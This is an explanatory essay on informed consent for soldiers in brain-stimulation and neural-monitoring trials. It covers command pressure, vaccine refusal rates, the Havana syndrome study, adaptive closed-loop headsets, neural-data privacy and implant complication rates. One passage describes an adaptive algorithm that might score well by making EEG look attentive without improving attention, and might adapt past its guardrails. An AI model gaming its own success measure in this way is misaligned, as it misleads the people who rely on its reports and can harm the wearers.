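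Moreno and colleagues argue that service members have sound judgement, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they can't make an informed choice. They object to grouping soldiers with children, prisoners or the economically disadvantaged, as they say McManus and colleagues (2007) and Efthimios Parasidis (2016) do. In their view, a soldier may reasonably accept considerable personal risk for a significant military benefit. They also think researchers sometimes overcompensate for soldiers' supposed vulnerability, and that many people who rule out brain implants for healthy people lack a convincing ethical argument.

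The two sides are partly addressing different questions. An adult private can weigh the risks of a headset, but so can most prisoners, and research rules still protect prisoners because other people control their daily lives. A person with good judgement may still not feel able to act on it, and Moreno and colleagues themselves accept that rank and peer pressure can undermine a signed form. Volunteer soldiers differ from prisoners, though, because they chose to join.

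The remedy depends on whether soldiers lack judgement or face pressure from their surroundings. Someone else would have to decide for soldiers who lacked judgement, or keep them out of research. If the problem is pressure, researchers can change who asks, who is present and who learns the answer. Changing these conditions is the better remedy because it leaves the decision with the soldier.

### Does enlistment already give consent?

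In *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military*, Wolfendale and Clarke (2008) start from the fact that armies rarely ask recruits for consent, whether to a haircut, a training exercise or a war. They argue that volunteers, by joining, implicitly consent to being used in ways the military's legitimate ends require, on the understanding that it will take reasonable measures to limit the risks.

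This consent has to be broad because nobody can list future weapons, training methods and medical procedures in advance. Few recruits know, for example, that pilots undergo special training to withstand high G-forces, yet air forces don't seek separate consent for it. Wolfendale and Clarke conclude that a military may order troops to take an experimental vaccine or drug if it is reasonable to believe that this serves the troops' own interests. They also see limits, such as when an officer puts subordinates to work on her private farm.

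One objection is that soldiers shouldn't lose the rights they fight to protect. Wolfendale and Clarke reply that soldiers already give up some freedom of speech and political activity so that the force can function, and accept compulsory vaccines. Anyone who would exempt experimental drugs must explain why they are different. One reason, as with the Gulf War products, is that no regulator has yet judged them safe and effective for the intended use.

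Even on Wolfendale and Clarke's view, enlisting does not imply consent to the headset trial. They hold that a military's duty of care generally rules out using its members in medical experiments, even ones that would benefit the military. They think the Army failed in that duty when it ran its secret LSD tests. But if an army issued the headset as equipment instead of running a trial, it could claim implied consent for much the same exercise.

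Latheef and Henschke examine three further reasons why a soldier might have to accept an enhancement. The first is that soldiers owe it to their future, improved selves. Latheef and Henschke reject this because the enhanced soldier is still the same person, and because current devices don't improve anyone enough for the later self to overrule the earlier one.

Latheef and Henschke find the argument from moral decisions more persuasive. Suppose a soldier can choose between a familiar weapon and a less familiar one that is equally effective against the enemy but much less likely to kill civilians. The soldier ought to take the second. By the same reasoning, a soldier who makes life-and-death decisions ought to accept a device that reliably improves them. The third argument, that soldiers signed up to follow orders, adds weight if the device is non-invasive and its effects are temporary. Latheef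 and Henschke attach many conditions. The benefit must be more than likely, side effects count against any obligation, and the argument weakens for conscripts and for recruits whose poverty or lack of education the military exploited. They insist that soldiers keep a right to say no.

The argument that soldiers have a moral duty to accept enhancement fails in a trial, because it assumes the headset works, and researchers run the trial to find out whether it does. Latheef and Henschke themselves cite evidence that some commercial brain stimulators work less well than expected, as well as a few reports of blackouts and seizures. Even a soldier who has a duty to accept a proven device might still be entitled to make that choice without being compelled by a captain.

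### Five sources of pressure

If a captain orders a private into a trial and the private could be punished for refusing, that is coercion, which the recruitment rules forbid. But service members obey out of habit as well as legal duty. Latheef and Henschke cite Stanley Milgram's psychology experiments, in which many people followed an authority figure's instructions even when they were morally objectionable. A superior who relies on that habit to get agreement, without any threat, exerts undue influence.

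Hinting that a refusal will cost someone a promotion is coercion. The question is harder when the military has a safety reason to treat those who refuse differently. According to Parliament of Australia's *Anthrax Vaccinations* (2002), Australian forces told their members that they could decline the anthrax vaccine without punishment or discrimination, but that they might not be allowed to deploy to some areas. In 2003, as ships and personnel prepared for the Gulf, the forces decided to send home members who refused the vaccine (Robertson, *And Anthrax*, 2003).

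Someone who has trained for months for a deployment may well see being sent home as a penalty. The Australian policy is still defensible, as is grounding an exhausted pilot who declines a go pill, because an unprotected person may be in more danger. That justification doesn't apply to a headset trial, because researchers don't yet know that the device protects anyone. A commander who made a posting depend on taking part would therefore be coercing people.

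Military training teaches recruits to put the group before themselves, and Latheef and Henschke describe soldiers who may not feel able to refuse because they would be letting their comrades down. A soldier who joins a study because friends are joining has still made a choice, for a reason many civilians would recognise. Peer loyalty becomes undue influence when someone exploits it, for example if a sergeant announces that the platoon is two volunteers short, or a researcher asks for a show of hands.

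A soldier may worry about being the only person on watch without a headset, and about a friend dying as a result. This worry depends on the belief that the headset works. If recruiters encourage that belief, the soldier agrees because of a mistaken belief, so the recruiters have failed to inform the soldier properly and may also have exerted undue influence. If the researchers say clearly that the device is unproven, the worry will be much weaker.

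Curiosity and the hope of an advantage are ordinary motives for taking part, and neither counts as coercion or undue influence. The exceptions are rewards so large that they distort judgement, and benefits the person should receive anyway, such as medical care. Withholding care from people who decline makes them worse off for refusing.

Military doctors, who are supposed to protect soldiers, can also come under pressure. A review led by a UK Ministry of Defence scientist, *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence* (Casey, Pattyn and colleagues, 2025), warned that too strong a bias towards mission success could threaten the autonomy of military doctors and other personnel.

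### What soldiers say about joining studies

Little research has examined service members' own views on taking part in studies, and it concerns health research, not enhancement. Townsend, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Military personnel perspectives on participating in health research*, screened 219 publications and found only ten studies that met their criteria. All ten were American, and most dealt with veterans, who no longer have a commander. People joined to help others, out of duty to fellow service members, and for personal benefit, often with more than one of these motives. In one study, participants thought the support of unit commanders was important but recognised that coercion could bias who took part.

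Only one of the ten dealt solely with people still serving. In *US Military Service Members' Reasons for Deciding to Participate in Health Research*, Cook, Melvin and Doorenbos (2017) interviewed 18 service members about 34 decisions to join 27 studies. The participants' reasons concerned other people, themselves, and how well the study suited them. Personal benefit often meant access to a new treatment, particularly an alternative to medication, which the headset trial would not offer to healthy soldiers.

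*How can we get Iraq- and Afghanistan-deployed US Veterans to participate*, a study of ten focus groups with 89 veterans, found that adequate payment and a sense of duty to other veterans were both important, and that many people needed both. One veteran would take part "for my brothers and sisters in arms", while another had noticed the $150 on the invitation letter. On-duty soldiers generally can't be paid for research, so researchers probably have to rely more on their sense of duty. Duty is a good motive, but it is also the one a superior can most easily exploit.

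These studies do not show how free soldiers feel to refuse because, as Townsend and colleagues point out, they included only people who had agreed to take part in research. Someone who felt unable to decline a trial might also feel unable to complain about it to an interviewer.

The pilot survey *Neuroenhancements in the Military* covered the attitudes of mid-ranking staff officers, chosen because they are likely to hold command as enhancement devices spread. Few of those invited replied, and the researchers cautioned that their sample did not represent the military as a whole. They suggested that later studies include enlisted personnel, who would be most of the recruits for a headset study.

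Medical students also work in a hierarchy, but in *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*, focus groups widely reported no pressure to join a trial run during their surgery rotation. They thought it important that the rotation's director had no part in seeking consent, and one student might have been "a little more inclined" to agree if the director had sent the invitation. This supports keeping a service member's captain out of recruitment, though a rotation director doesn't usually control where students live or when they can go home.

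### How often soldiers refuse

Refusal rates are better evidence than interviews because they show what people did. The largest figures concern vaccines. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British Ministry of Defence strongly recommended an anthrax vaccine to troops but let them choose whether to take it. Of the roughly 16,500 troops offered it, only 8,103 had accepted, according to the minister's figures in Norton-Taylor (2003), *Troops shun anthrax jab*. About half declined, although commanders thought Iraq might use biological weapons.

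Anthrax vaccination was compulsory in the United States. About 219,000 people had received the vaccine when South China Morning Post's *Troops refuse shots for anthrax* reported that the military had disciplined or discharged about 200 for refusing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up in the Air About Anthrax* also put refusals at around 200, or about one for every 1,100 people vaccinated. The official count excludes people who avoided the order by leaving, such as the quarter of a Connecticut Air National Guard squadron that quit.

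The countries, years and threats differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to compulsion. Still, the British result shows that large numbers of soldiers will refuse something their ministry recommends if they believe they are allowed to. They might not refuse a study as readily, because fears about the vaccine's side effects were widely reported, whereas a headset might seem harmless or even exciting.

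Soldiers must also know that they have a choice. In the Gulf War, after commanders made the botulinum vaccine voluntary, 88% of the American troops who took it said nobody had told them it was optional. Wolfendale and Clarke take this figure from a legal scholar's 1997 article.

Wolfendale and Clarke cite a British study in which personnel reported that the voluntary anthrax policy, with its written consent, had made them more anxious about the vaccine. They take this to mean that consent fits badly with military life. Another explanation is that troops who were normally vaccinated without being asked wondered what was wrong with this vaccine when they had to sign for it. The British troops were plainly able to choose, and their anxiety is a reason to explain the choice better.

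The British programme also let researchers ask people why they had refused. King's College London's *Why do UK military personnel refuse the anthrax vaccine?* (2008) describes a survey of 5,302 people who had deployed to Iraq and been offered the vaccine. Researchers could run a similar survey after a headset trial.

Figures for research itself are less direct. The Millennium Cohort Study, a long-term survey of American service members' health, invited 256,400 people in its first round, and about 77,000 (30%) took part. Ignoring a questionnaire is much easier than refusing a researcher in front of one's platoon, and some people may never have opened the invitation. According to *The impact of deployment experience and prior healthcare utilization on enrollment*, combat specialists were less likely to enrol than any other occupational group, though people who had deployed were more likely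 to enrol than those who had not.

Trial registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of studies, also give little sign that soldiers enroll in research in large numbers. Among studies that enrolled only service members, 44% reached at least 85% of their recruitment target. Recruiting was about as difficult in comparable studies with few or no service members. If commanders were routinely filling trials, military studies should recruit more easily than civilian ones. These overall figures can hide individual studies in which soldiers had no real choice.

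### The Havana syndrome study

A recent American case shows how people can be pressured into a study despite a consent form and a review board. Since late 2016, American diplomats, intelligence officers and soldiers have reported sudden sensations of noise and pressure, followed by problems such as vertigo, migraine and cognitive impairment. The condition became known as Havana syndrome, after the city where the first widely reported cases occurred. Over nearly five years, researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, compared more than 80 government employees and adult relatives with healthy volunteers, the laboratory magazine MLO reported. In March 2024 they published two papers that found severe symptoms but no brain injury visible on scans.

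Some participants then complained about bias, mishandled medical data and pressure to join. In April the NIH review board opened an investigation. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the board asked participants on a form whether they had felt "pressured" to join or stay, and whether anyone had led them to believe they had to take part to get medical care elsewhere. In late August the NIH stopped the study, which was meant to follow the patients for years. A spokeswoman said the study had not met its consent rules because participants had been coerced, though not by NIH researchers.

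CNN's *NIH cancels ‘Havana Syndrome’ research, citing unethical coercion of participants* noted that the NIH did not say who had coerced the participants. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH ends ‘Havana syndrome’ research over coercion concerns* reported that some patients alleged the CIA had made taking part a condition of receiving health care, which the agency has denied. If the allegation is true, this was clearly coercion, because sick people faced losing care if they refused.

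Although the study was about illness rather than enhancement, and many participants were civilians, it is relevant to the headset trial because the coercion came from outside the research team. Researchers can follow every recruitment rule and still enrol someone whose employer has made refusal impossible. The government also had an interest in the results. In March 2023, before the NIH papers appeared, an intelligence assessment cited the study in concluding that a foreign adversary was probably not responsible. The board acted only after participants complained, when the researchers had already published their first results.

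### How to tell whether refusal is real

Private conversations of equal length would keep soldiers waiting outside from guessing who agreed to the headset trial. But once the trial's ten nights begin, the whole company can see who goes to the laboratory. The researchers could hide refusals by recruiting more volunteers than they need, from several companies, and drawing lots among them. A soldier who stays in barracks might then have declined, failed the medical screening or lost the draw. This works only if a fair number of volunteers lose the draw.

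The researchers need to know how many people refuse, but not their names. The command should not receive the names or the number of refusals in a single company, because a captain who learns that three out of 120 declined can probably work out who they were.

Most soldiers would care more about what happens after they refuse. Keeping refusals secret helps prevent retaliation, but if nobody records who refused, nobody can check whether those people later got worse postings, fewer promotions or less leave. One solution is for someone outside the chain of command, such as the review board, to hold a sealed list, compare personnel files after a year or two, and then destroy the list. The comparison should include duties during the study, since extra guard shifts are an easy way to punish a refusal. One company would produce too few refusals to distinguish retaliation from bad luck, so the board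 would need to combine results from many studies. Soldiers would also have to trust whoever kept the list.

An anonymous survey needs less trust but gives weaker evidence. The NIH board's questions about pressure would be a good basis for it if the researchers also asked them of people who declined, and did so before the study ended.

If all 120 soldiers agree to ten nights of short sleep and brain stimulation, the review board should ask why. Universal agreement doesn't prove that anyone pressured them, but the board can test for pressure. It could have the researchers randomly choose some platoons and invite each as a group. In the other platoons, a civilian would invite each soldier individually, and the soldier would reply privately. If many more soldiers decline in private, some of those who agreed in the group probably did not feel free to refuse.

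## What does adaptive AI change about informed consent?

To give informed consent, a soldier who feels free to refuse the headset still has to know what it will do. Researchers can state a pill's dose in advance, but an adaptive headset sets the dose during the study, using recordings made after the soldier signs. Researchers can explain beforehand how the headset adjusts the dose, but not which doses the soldier will receive.

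### The closed-loop cycle

The headset records a short stretch of EEG, and its classifier estimates whether the soldier's attention is lapsing. If so, the headset stimulates the brain at a strength and time that the software selects. The software then checks the result, for example whether the soldier reacted faster to the next signal, and updates its model to favour settings that worked.

A closed-loop headset responds to the brain, and it is adaptive if it also updates the rule it uses to respond. An adaptive headset may respond to the same EEG pattern differently on the tenth night than on the first, when the soldier agreed to wear it. Most magnetic stimulation doesn't respond to the brain at all. According to *Precision in Delivery, Variability in Response*, a review of the field, operators usually choose the target and settings beforehand and don't change them.

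Researchers in Germany have run the whole cycle on 25 healthy volunteers (Humaidan, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*). They applied magnetic pulses to the motor areas of the brain and measured how strongly a hand muscle twitched. The effect of a pulse depends partly on when it arrives within a wave of brain activity, so they divided the wave into eight phases. An algorithm picked a phase for each of 400 training trials and was scored on the size of the twitch. Some sessions rewarded larger twitches and others smaller ones, and the volunteers did not know which kind they were in.

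The algorithm partly succeeded. Immediately after training for larger twitches, pulses at the learned phase produced larger twitches. After training for smaller twitches, the twitches did not shrink significantly, and half an hour later they had grown. The team attributes this to hundreds of paired pulses strengthening the pathway regardless of phase. When people repeated the same kind of session, the algorithm never settled on the same phase twice.

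### Risks that change as the model adapts

Humaidan and colleagues could truthfully tell volunteers what the algorithm could change, but not which phase it would choose, and a promise of smaller twitches would have been wrong. This uncertainty mattered little for safety because the algorithm controlled only the timing of the pulses, while the researchers set their strength, position and number.

The headset's algorithm would control more of the dose. If a soldier's attention lapses more often each night, a headset that stimulates at every lapse will deliver more current on the tenth night than on the first, even if nobody changes a setting. The algorithm may also learn that stronger current prevents more lapses. Researchers might then expose exhausted soldiers to a total dose that nobody had tested on exhausted people.

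The software's measure of success poses another danger. If it counts only the lapses that its own classifier detects, stimulation that merely makes the EEG look attentive will score as well as stimulation that improves the soldier's attention. Humaidan and colleagues avoided this by scoring a muscle twitch instead of the EEG. The headset researchers could score reaction times.

James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, has raised a similar concern about an implant meant to restore sight. Its AI compares what wearers are trying to see with what they perceive, then adjusts the implant's signals. Giordano told Sternstein that the system might adapt in ways that delay images or leave out parts of the scene. Christopher Steele, of the consortium that helped fund the prototype, said it has guardrails against unsafe adaptation. Giordano doubts that guardrails will always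 hold in a system that keeps learning.

Fixed limits solve most of this problem. Engineers can build limits on the current's strength, its total per night and the hours of use into the hardware, where a software update can't raise them. Soldiers would then consent to the most the device can deliver, and the review board could assess that maximum. The board can't meet after every automatic update, but it could approve the limits once and treat any increase as a new proposal that needs fresh consent. A current within the limits could still make a soldier's attention worse, so researchers would also have to stop if that happened.

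It is better to freeze the model each night and let researchers check the update the next day before they load it than to freeze the model before the trial. Freezing it for the whole trial seems safer, but the learned phases in the German experiment suggest that the best setting varies from session to session, so the headset could keep applying a setting that no longer fits. Researchers would also learn little from such a trial about an adaptive headset that the Army might issue later.

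### Effects the wearer cannot notice

Kamieński, writing in Bioethics Today, argues that informed consent can't fully address how a closed-loop interface affects autonomy. On the traditional view, people are autonomous when they act intentionally, understand what they are doing and are free of undue control. Kamieński accepts that the device can't implant goals, so soldiers may still act intentionally. But he compares its effect to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. The device might narrow the options a soldier considers while the soldier still feels in control. Unlike caffeine, which coffee drinkers can usually feel, it may work without the soldier's awareness. A soldier can therefore agree to wear it without being able to understand its influence from moment to moment.

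He adds two other ways of thinking about autonomy. One concerns the sense of owning one's actions. Some patients with deep-brain stimulators lost this sense and said they felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll". The other treats autonomy as dependent on relationships, which now include those with machines. If the device misreads a soldier's brain and contributes to a wrongful act, it is hard to say whether the soldier, the commander or the manufacturer is responsible.

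There is good evidence that people can't tell whether a stimulator is on. In *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour*, an experiment with weak alternating current, 16 of 24 participants mistook the sham for real stimulation. Tingling, itching and sleepiness were about equally common with and without the current. Yet participants retained more after real stimulation than after the sham.

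This supports only part of Kamieński's argument. The participants did not notice the current, but the experiment did not test whether it altered their judgement without their knowledge. Humaidan and colleagues did not test effects on behaviour. Kamieński also cites a study in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time, but they could see the advice and were free to reject it.

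A device can still have a different effect from the one a volunteer expects. *Combined Use of Electroencephalography and Transcranial Electrical Stimulation*, a systematic review, describes closed-loop stimulation during sleep that improved performance on generalised material but not on repeated items. A consent form that promised "better memory" would have misled volunteers about which material they would do better on.

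Consent is still possible despite the gap Kamieński describes. Patients can validly consent to a general anaesthetic, even though they will understand nothing while it lasts, because they know this beforehand and an anaesthetist watches over them. The headset volunteers need the same protection, so the consent form should say that they may not notice effects, and someone independent should test their attention, mood and judgement every night. After the study, each soldier should be able to see when the device stimulated them and how strongly. Showing them this during the study would reveal who had the sham.

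Asking the soldiers for consent again would help little with this problem, since they can report only what they have noticed. Freezing the model wouldn't help either, because a device that doesn't change can also affect them without their noticing.

### The Neurable study

A headset that only records avoids the risks of stimulation, but the neural data it produces may outlast the study. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's work with Neurable, a Boston company, is a current example. The government's award record, *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), lists a value of $1,200,553 and dates of June 2025 to February 2027 for the work.

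According to Marine Corps Times, the researchers plan to measure performance under different conditions, such as memory with and without sleep deprivation, and compare it with EEG to find patterns that accompany good and poor performance. The headset would then alert wearers to significant changes, in the hope that they learn to adjust their behaviour and brainwaves. The device doesn't stimulate the brain, so it relies on wearers to make these adjustments themselves.

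Under the larger plan described in the award record, special operations and air support personnel would wear EEG hearing protection on duty and commercial headphones off duty, both of which would collect data continuously. The company also hopes to track heart rate, movement, and facial or eye movements. Its algorithms would estimate attention, stress and mental fatigue, and screen for signs of mild brain injury. The system would give immediate feedback to "both the soldier and commander".

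*Real Science, No Mess* (Piper, 2026), on Neurable's website, describes earlier tests in which the laboratory found that the company's headphones recorded brainwave power about as well as a gel-based research headset. In another test, researchers interrupted people during a colour-naming task, and the company's "focus score" fell, then took 20 to 30 seconds to recover. Higher scores went with faster correct answers. These results suggest that the score can detect distraction in a laboratory, but not that it can identify a pilot who is about to make a mistake.

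Neurable says it filters out EEG data that its algorithms don't need and encrypts the rest in transit. Its co-founder, Adam Molnar, says hackers could not make sense of it. William Aue, head of the laboratory's cognitive neuroscience section, told Sternstein that the laboratory anonymises data during experiments and that participants are "fully informed" before they take part. He also said that people still need to discuss the technology's ethical use and what military doctrine might require.

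The critics worry more about the eventual use than about the experiment. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, warned that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains can't reach the desired state. Jared Genser, the foundation's co-founder, thinks that altering brainwaves calls for much more reflection than prescribing extra pull-ups. Molnar replied that the feedback is informational and "user-centered", much like a heart-rate monitor's.

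That comparison is difficult to reconcile with the award record. A heart-rate monitor that also reports to the wearer's commander is a different product from one that reports only to the wearer. The finished system also could not keep its users anonymous, because a commander who receives an alert about a tired pilot has to know which pilot it is.

An earlier Army award to Neurable, *Decoding Cognitive Fatigue* (2023), was worth about $1.9 million, but the government redacted its public abstract, so a volunteer would have learned little from it about where the technology was heading.

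### What later algorithms could read

Pauzauskie notes that EEG can already reveal epilepsy, mild cognitive impairment and a range of emotions. Genser expects future AI to extract more information from old recordings and trace them back to particular people, so removing names protects those people only for a time.

Recent research partly supports Genser. In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) used two public collections of EEG recordings, one of 9 people and one of 54, in which each person imagined movements in two sessions. They trained programs on the first session, then tested whether the programs could match recordings from the second to the same people. The best program was right 90.8% of the time in both collections, compared with about 11% and 2% for guessing.

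Matching two brain recordings to the same person doesn't by itself reveal that person's name. For *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated 34 types of brain data on a five-point scale. For the EEG power spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is, they rated the chance of telling individuals apart at 4 but the chance of re-identifying someone at 2.5. They thought re-identification unlikely mainly because few reference databases link brain recordings to names. Their ratings exclude other information about the person, which they advise researchers to consider separately.

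Both reasons for reassurance are weaker in the military. If the Air Force recorded its personnel's EEG on and off duty, it would create the reference database that outsiders lack. In the headset study, the captain would know which 120 soldiers were in the company and which nights each was away, and might easily match even an unnamed recording to a soldier.

Researchers can disguise recordings before sharing them. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method cut the best program's success at identifying people to 15.6% and 9.9%, but also lowered accuracy in decoding the imagined movements by 7.0 and 2.1 percentage points. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, used AI to produce anonymised sleep EEG that remained useful for identifying sleep stages. These methods hide whose recording it is, but not necessarily signs of illness in it, so someone who learns the person's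 name another way may still be able to find medical information.

Renewed consent works better for new analyses of stored recordings than for unnoticed effects, because researchers can ask participants before each new kind of analysis. But they can ask only if somebody keeps a key linking recordings to names, and that key is a privacy risk. An organisation outside the defence department could hold it until an agreed deletion date. Limiting adaptation or freezing the model doesn't prevent new analyses, because anyone with the recordings can run a newer algorithm on them.

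### Who may see a soldier's neural data?

Researchers and the department's inspectors can see the recordings. Whether a commander sees them depends on the protocol and on what the soldier signs. The recordings can affect a soldier's duties and perhaps their security clearance, and the consent form must warn of this. A project that looks for brain injury, as Neurable's does, is especially likely to produce findings about fitness for duty.

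A certificate of confidentiality gives research volunteers the strongest protection available. Under the Public Health Service Act, it covers sensitive research information if there is even a very small risk that someone could deduce the person's identity, so EEG recordings without names should qualify. Its ban on disclosure holds even in court unless the participant consents. But the law allows disclosure when other laws require it, and it is unclear whether a military duty to report unfit personnel would count. The law also allows the information to be used in other research that follows federal rules, so a certificate doesn't stop scientists from applying a later algorithm to the recordings. It also doesn't protect a soldier who wears the headset as issued equipment rather than as a research volunteer.

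State neural-data laws offer soldiers limited protection. By mid-2026, Pluribus News had counted five such laws, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Collins (2026) told Vermont legislators in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that states have generally extended consumer privacy laws to protect people who buy and use neural devices. A soldier who buys Neurable's headphones in one of these states may therefore have rights that a soldier wearing the same headphones for an Air Force study lacks. The laws also define neural data differently. Spivack and Victory (2025) note in *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* that Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, which would exclude recordings from nerves in the arm.

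No comprehensive federal privacy law protects neural data. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices case by case. It might, for example, pursue a company that broke its promises about soldiers' data. The federal health privacy law covers neural data collected in medical settings. Members of Congress have introduced neural-data bills, but Congress has not enacted them, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*.

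California came closest to addressing the soldier's situation with Assembly Bill 1883, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law restricts workplace AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), starts from the principle that nobody should have to trade privacy for a job. But a state generally can't regulate how the federal government runs its armed forces. The bill also had an exception for data used for safety, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, and an army would say that detecting tired soldiers is a safety measure.

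### Withdrawal that cannot undo training

Soldiers may leave a trial at any time, but they can't undo what it has already done to their brains. Many stimulation studies aim for lasting change, because training that wore off at once would be useless. Humaidan and colleagues found stronger connections between motor areas half an hour after training for larger twitches. They did not follow the volunteers for weeks, so nobody knows how long this lasted. The consent form should state that leaving stops further stimulation but may not reverse its effects. Limiting the total dose reduces the changes a soldier might want to undo, and follow-up tests can show whether any remain.

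A soldier's recordings may also have been used to train the model. Deleting the recordings doesn't remove their influence on it. To be sure of removing that influence, the company would have to retrain the model without them, and few companies will want to do that each time a volunteer leaves. Some companies don't get explicit consent in the first place. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reported that tens of millions of hours of consumers' EEG had been used this way.

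Keeping a soldier's recordings out of a shared model is easier than removing them later. Each headset can store its adjustments in a personal model that the researchers erase when the soldier leaves. They should add recordings to the shared model only after the ten nights, once the soldier has slept properly and agreed again. If the shared model is frozen until then, a soldier could withdraw during the trial and none of their data would remain in the software. A soldier who changes their mind a year later could still stop new uses of the recordings, but could not recall every copy of a model that the company had sold.

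### Ongoing consent

Giordano, giving his personal views, proposes that any access to or use of neural data should require "ongoing, active informed consent", so that serving and retired personnel can opt in or out without penalty. He also wants them to receive updates on adverse effects and to know whether care will be available if something goes wrong. The Common Rule already requires researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that might make them want to leave. Giordano's proposal goes further because silence would no longer count as agreement, and the duty would continue after military service.

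Renewing consent works best for decisions about data, since a veteran can take time to consider a request to reuse old recordings without a captain nearby. It is less reliable during the trial, because each renewal gives superiors and friends another chance to apply pressure. The recruitment rules that keep the captain out of the room should therefore apply every time consent is renewed.

Because the short nights impair judgement, researchers could also ask soldiers, while rested, to choose conditions that would end their participation, such as a headache lasting a full day or an attention score below a chosen level. If one of those conditions were met, the researchers would end the soldier's participation without asking for a decision while the soldier was tired. A tired soldier could still leave at once, but researchers should not accept agreement to a higher dose until the soldier has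 slept.

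## How much risk may a healthy volunteer take for a military benefit?

Some trials should not be run even if the soldiers in them give free and fully informed consent. Under the Common Rule, the review board weighs the risks against any benefit to the participants and the importance of the knowledge researchers can reasonably expect to gain.

In a trial of a treatment, the risks and benefits both concern health, often the same person's. A patient with Parkinson's disease may accept a small chance of bleeding in the brain in return for steadier hands. In the headset trial, a soldier faces ten nights of short sleep, perhaps some headaches, and a remote chance of something worse. If the trial succeeds, the Army gets better sentries. There is no common measure for weighing the soldier's risk against the Army's benefit, and the soldier may have left the service before any sentry wears the device.

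Moreno and colleagues consider whether soldiers themselves benefit, since better memory or aim might help them survive. They also compare enhancement with vaccination. Vaccinating one person does little for others, but mass vaccination protects nearly everyone. Similarly, an army with enough enhanced soldiers would be less likely to fail, which would protect most of its members. But they treat these gains as secondary because enhancement is meant to serve the mission. They warn that boards uneasy about counting military benefits may look for personal ones instead, such as resilience or language skills. A board that does this approves the study on grounds other than its real purpose.

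The Common Rule also makes the comparison uneven. A board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, and in a military study that importance lies mostly in later use, but the board leaves long-range effects out of the risks. It can therefore count a more attentive night watch in favour of the headset trial, but not count against it the prospect that the Army will use the headset to halve the number of guards. A board could correct for this by giving little weight to uses that are years away.

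### Evidence of benefit

The expected military benefit depends on how likely the device is to work, and the trials closest to the headset study are small. In one, Air Force researchers kept 40 volunteers awake for 34 hours and gave half of them vagus nerve stimulation through the skin of the neck and the other half a sham treatment. The stimulated group did better on tests of alertness and multitasking and reported less fatigue.

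This is encouraging, but with two groups of 20, researchers can reliably detect only a large effect. In a simple comparison of that size, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). The headset trial, with 60 soldiers in each group, would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. If the true effect were only 0.2, the trial would have about one chance in five of detecting it, and any result that passed the usual statistical test would make the headset look almost twice as good as it is.

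Repeated results are even rarer. The algorithm in the German magnetic stimulation experiment did not choose the same timing again. Moreno and colleagues describe the evidence that the Halo Sport headset improved thinking as anecdotal.

Researchers also have to ask whether results from other people hold for soldiers. Moreno and colleagues cite a 2009 National Research Council report on neuroscience for the Army that raised this doubt about studies of undergraduates and patients and suggested high-performance athletes as a closer match. If athletes are a close match, researchers can run the early trials on people who have no commander, though a sponsor might still take the doubt as a reason to recruit soldiers.

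### Where the implant figures come from

For surgically implanted devices, Moreno and colleagues give a 20–40% risk of surgical complications and a 24–50% risk of hardware complications. They cite Naufel and Klein (2020), *Brain-computer interface (BCI) researcher perspectives on neural data ownership and privacy*. That paper studies researchers' opinions about the ownership of brain data, so the complication rates must come from other work.

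Stimulators outside the brain can have similar complication rates. Eldabe, Buchser and Duarte (2016), in *Complications of spinal cord stimulation and peripheral nerve stimulation techniques*, reported that 30% to 40% of patients had one or more complications. The most common was a wire moving out of place, which happened to an average of about 15% of patients across ten sets of results on spinal cord stimulators. Wires broke in about 6%. Serious harm, such as nerve damage, was rare. Moreno and colleagues' figures may not describe these devices, but the comparison shows that a high complication rate can consist mostly of problems that need repair.

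The figures for implants in the brain itself are lower. Bullard et al. (2020) reviewed 240 articles on deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, usually to treat movement disorders. The most commonly reported problem was infection (4.57%), followed by faults in the pulse generator (3.25%), bleeding (2.86%), wires that moved (2.58%) or broke (2.56%), skin erosion (2.22%) and faulty extension cables (1.63%). Even if no patient had more than one of these problems, just under 20% of patients would be affected.

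There is less evidence on implanted brain-computer interfaces. Bullard et al. found 48 people who had received the Utah array, a small silicon grid of electrodes, only 18 of them as a long-term implant. The literature described few specific complications. BrainGate, an American research programme that has implanted sensors in people with paralysis since 2004, later reported 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, over 12,203 days of use. Nobody died, had an infection inside the skull, or needed the implant removed for safety reasons. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Results Indicate Low Rate of Adverse Events* described these interfaces as about as safe as conventional brain implants.

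That is reassuring for people who can't move, but the BrainGate implants lasted 872 days on average, so the total represents only about 14 people. If none of 14 people has a brain infection, the true rate could still be as high as 19%.

### Twenty volunteers

Suppose researchers wanted to implant a device in 20 healthy soldiers to improve their attention. The table shows how many complications they should expect at each rate.

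| Complication | Rate | Expected among 20 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical, any kind (Moreno and colleagues) | 20–40% | 4 to 8 |
| Hardware, any kind (Moreno and colleagues) | 24–50% | 5 to 10 |
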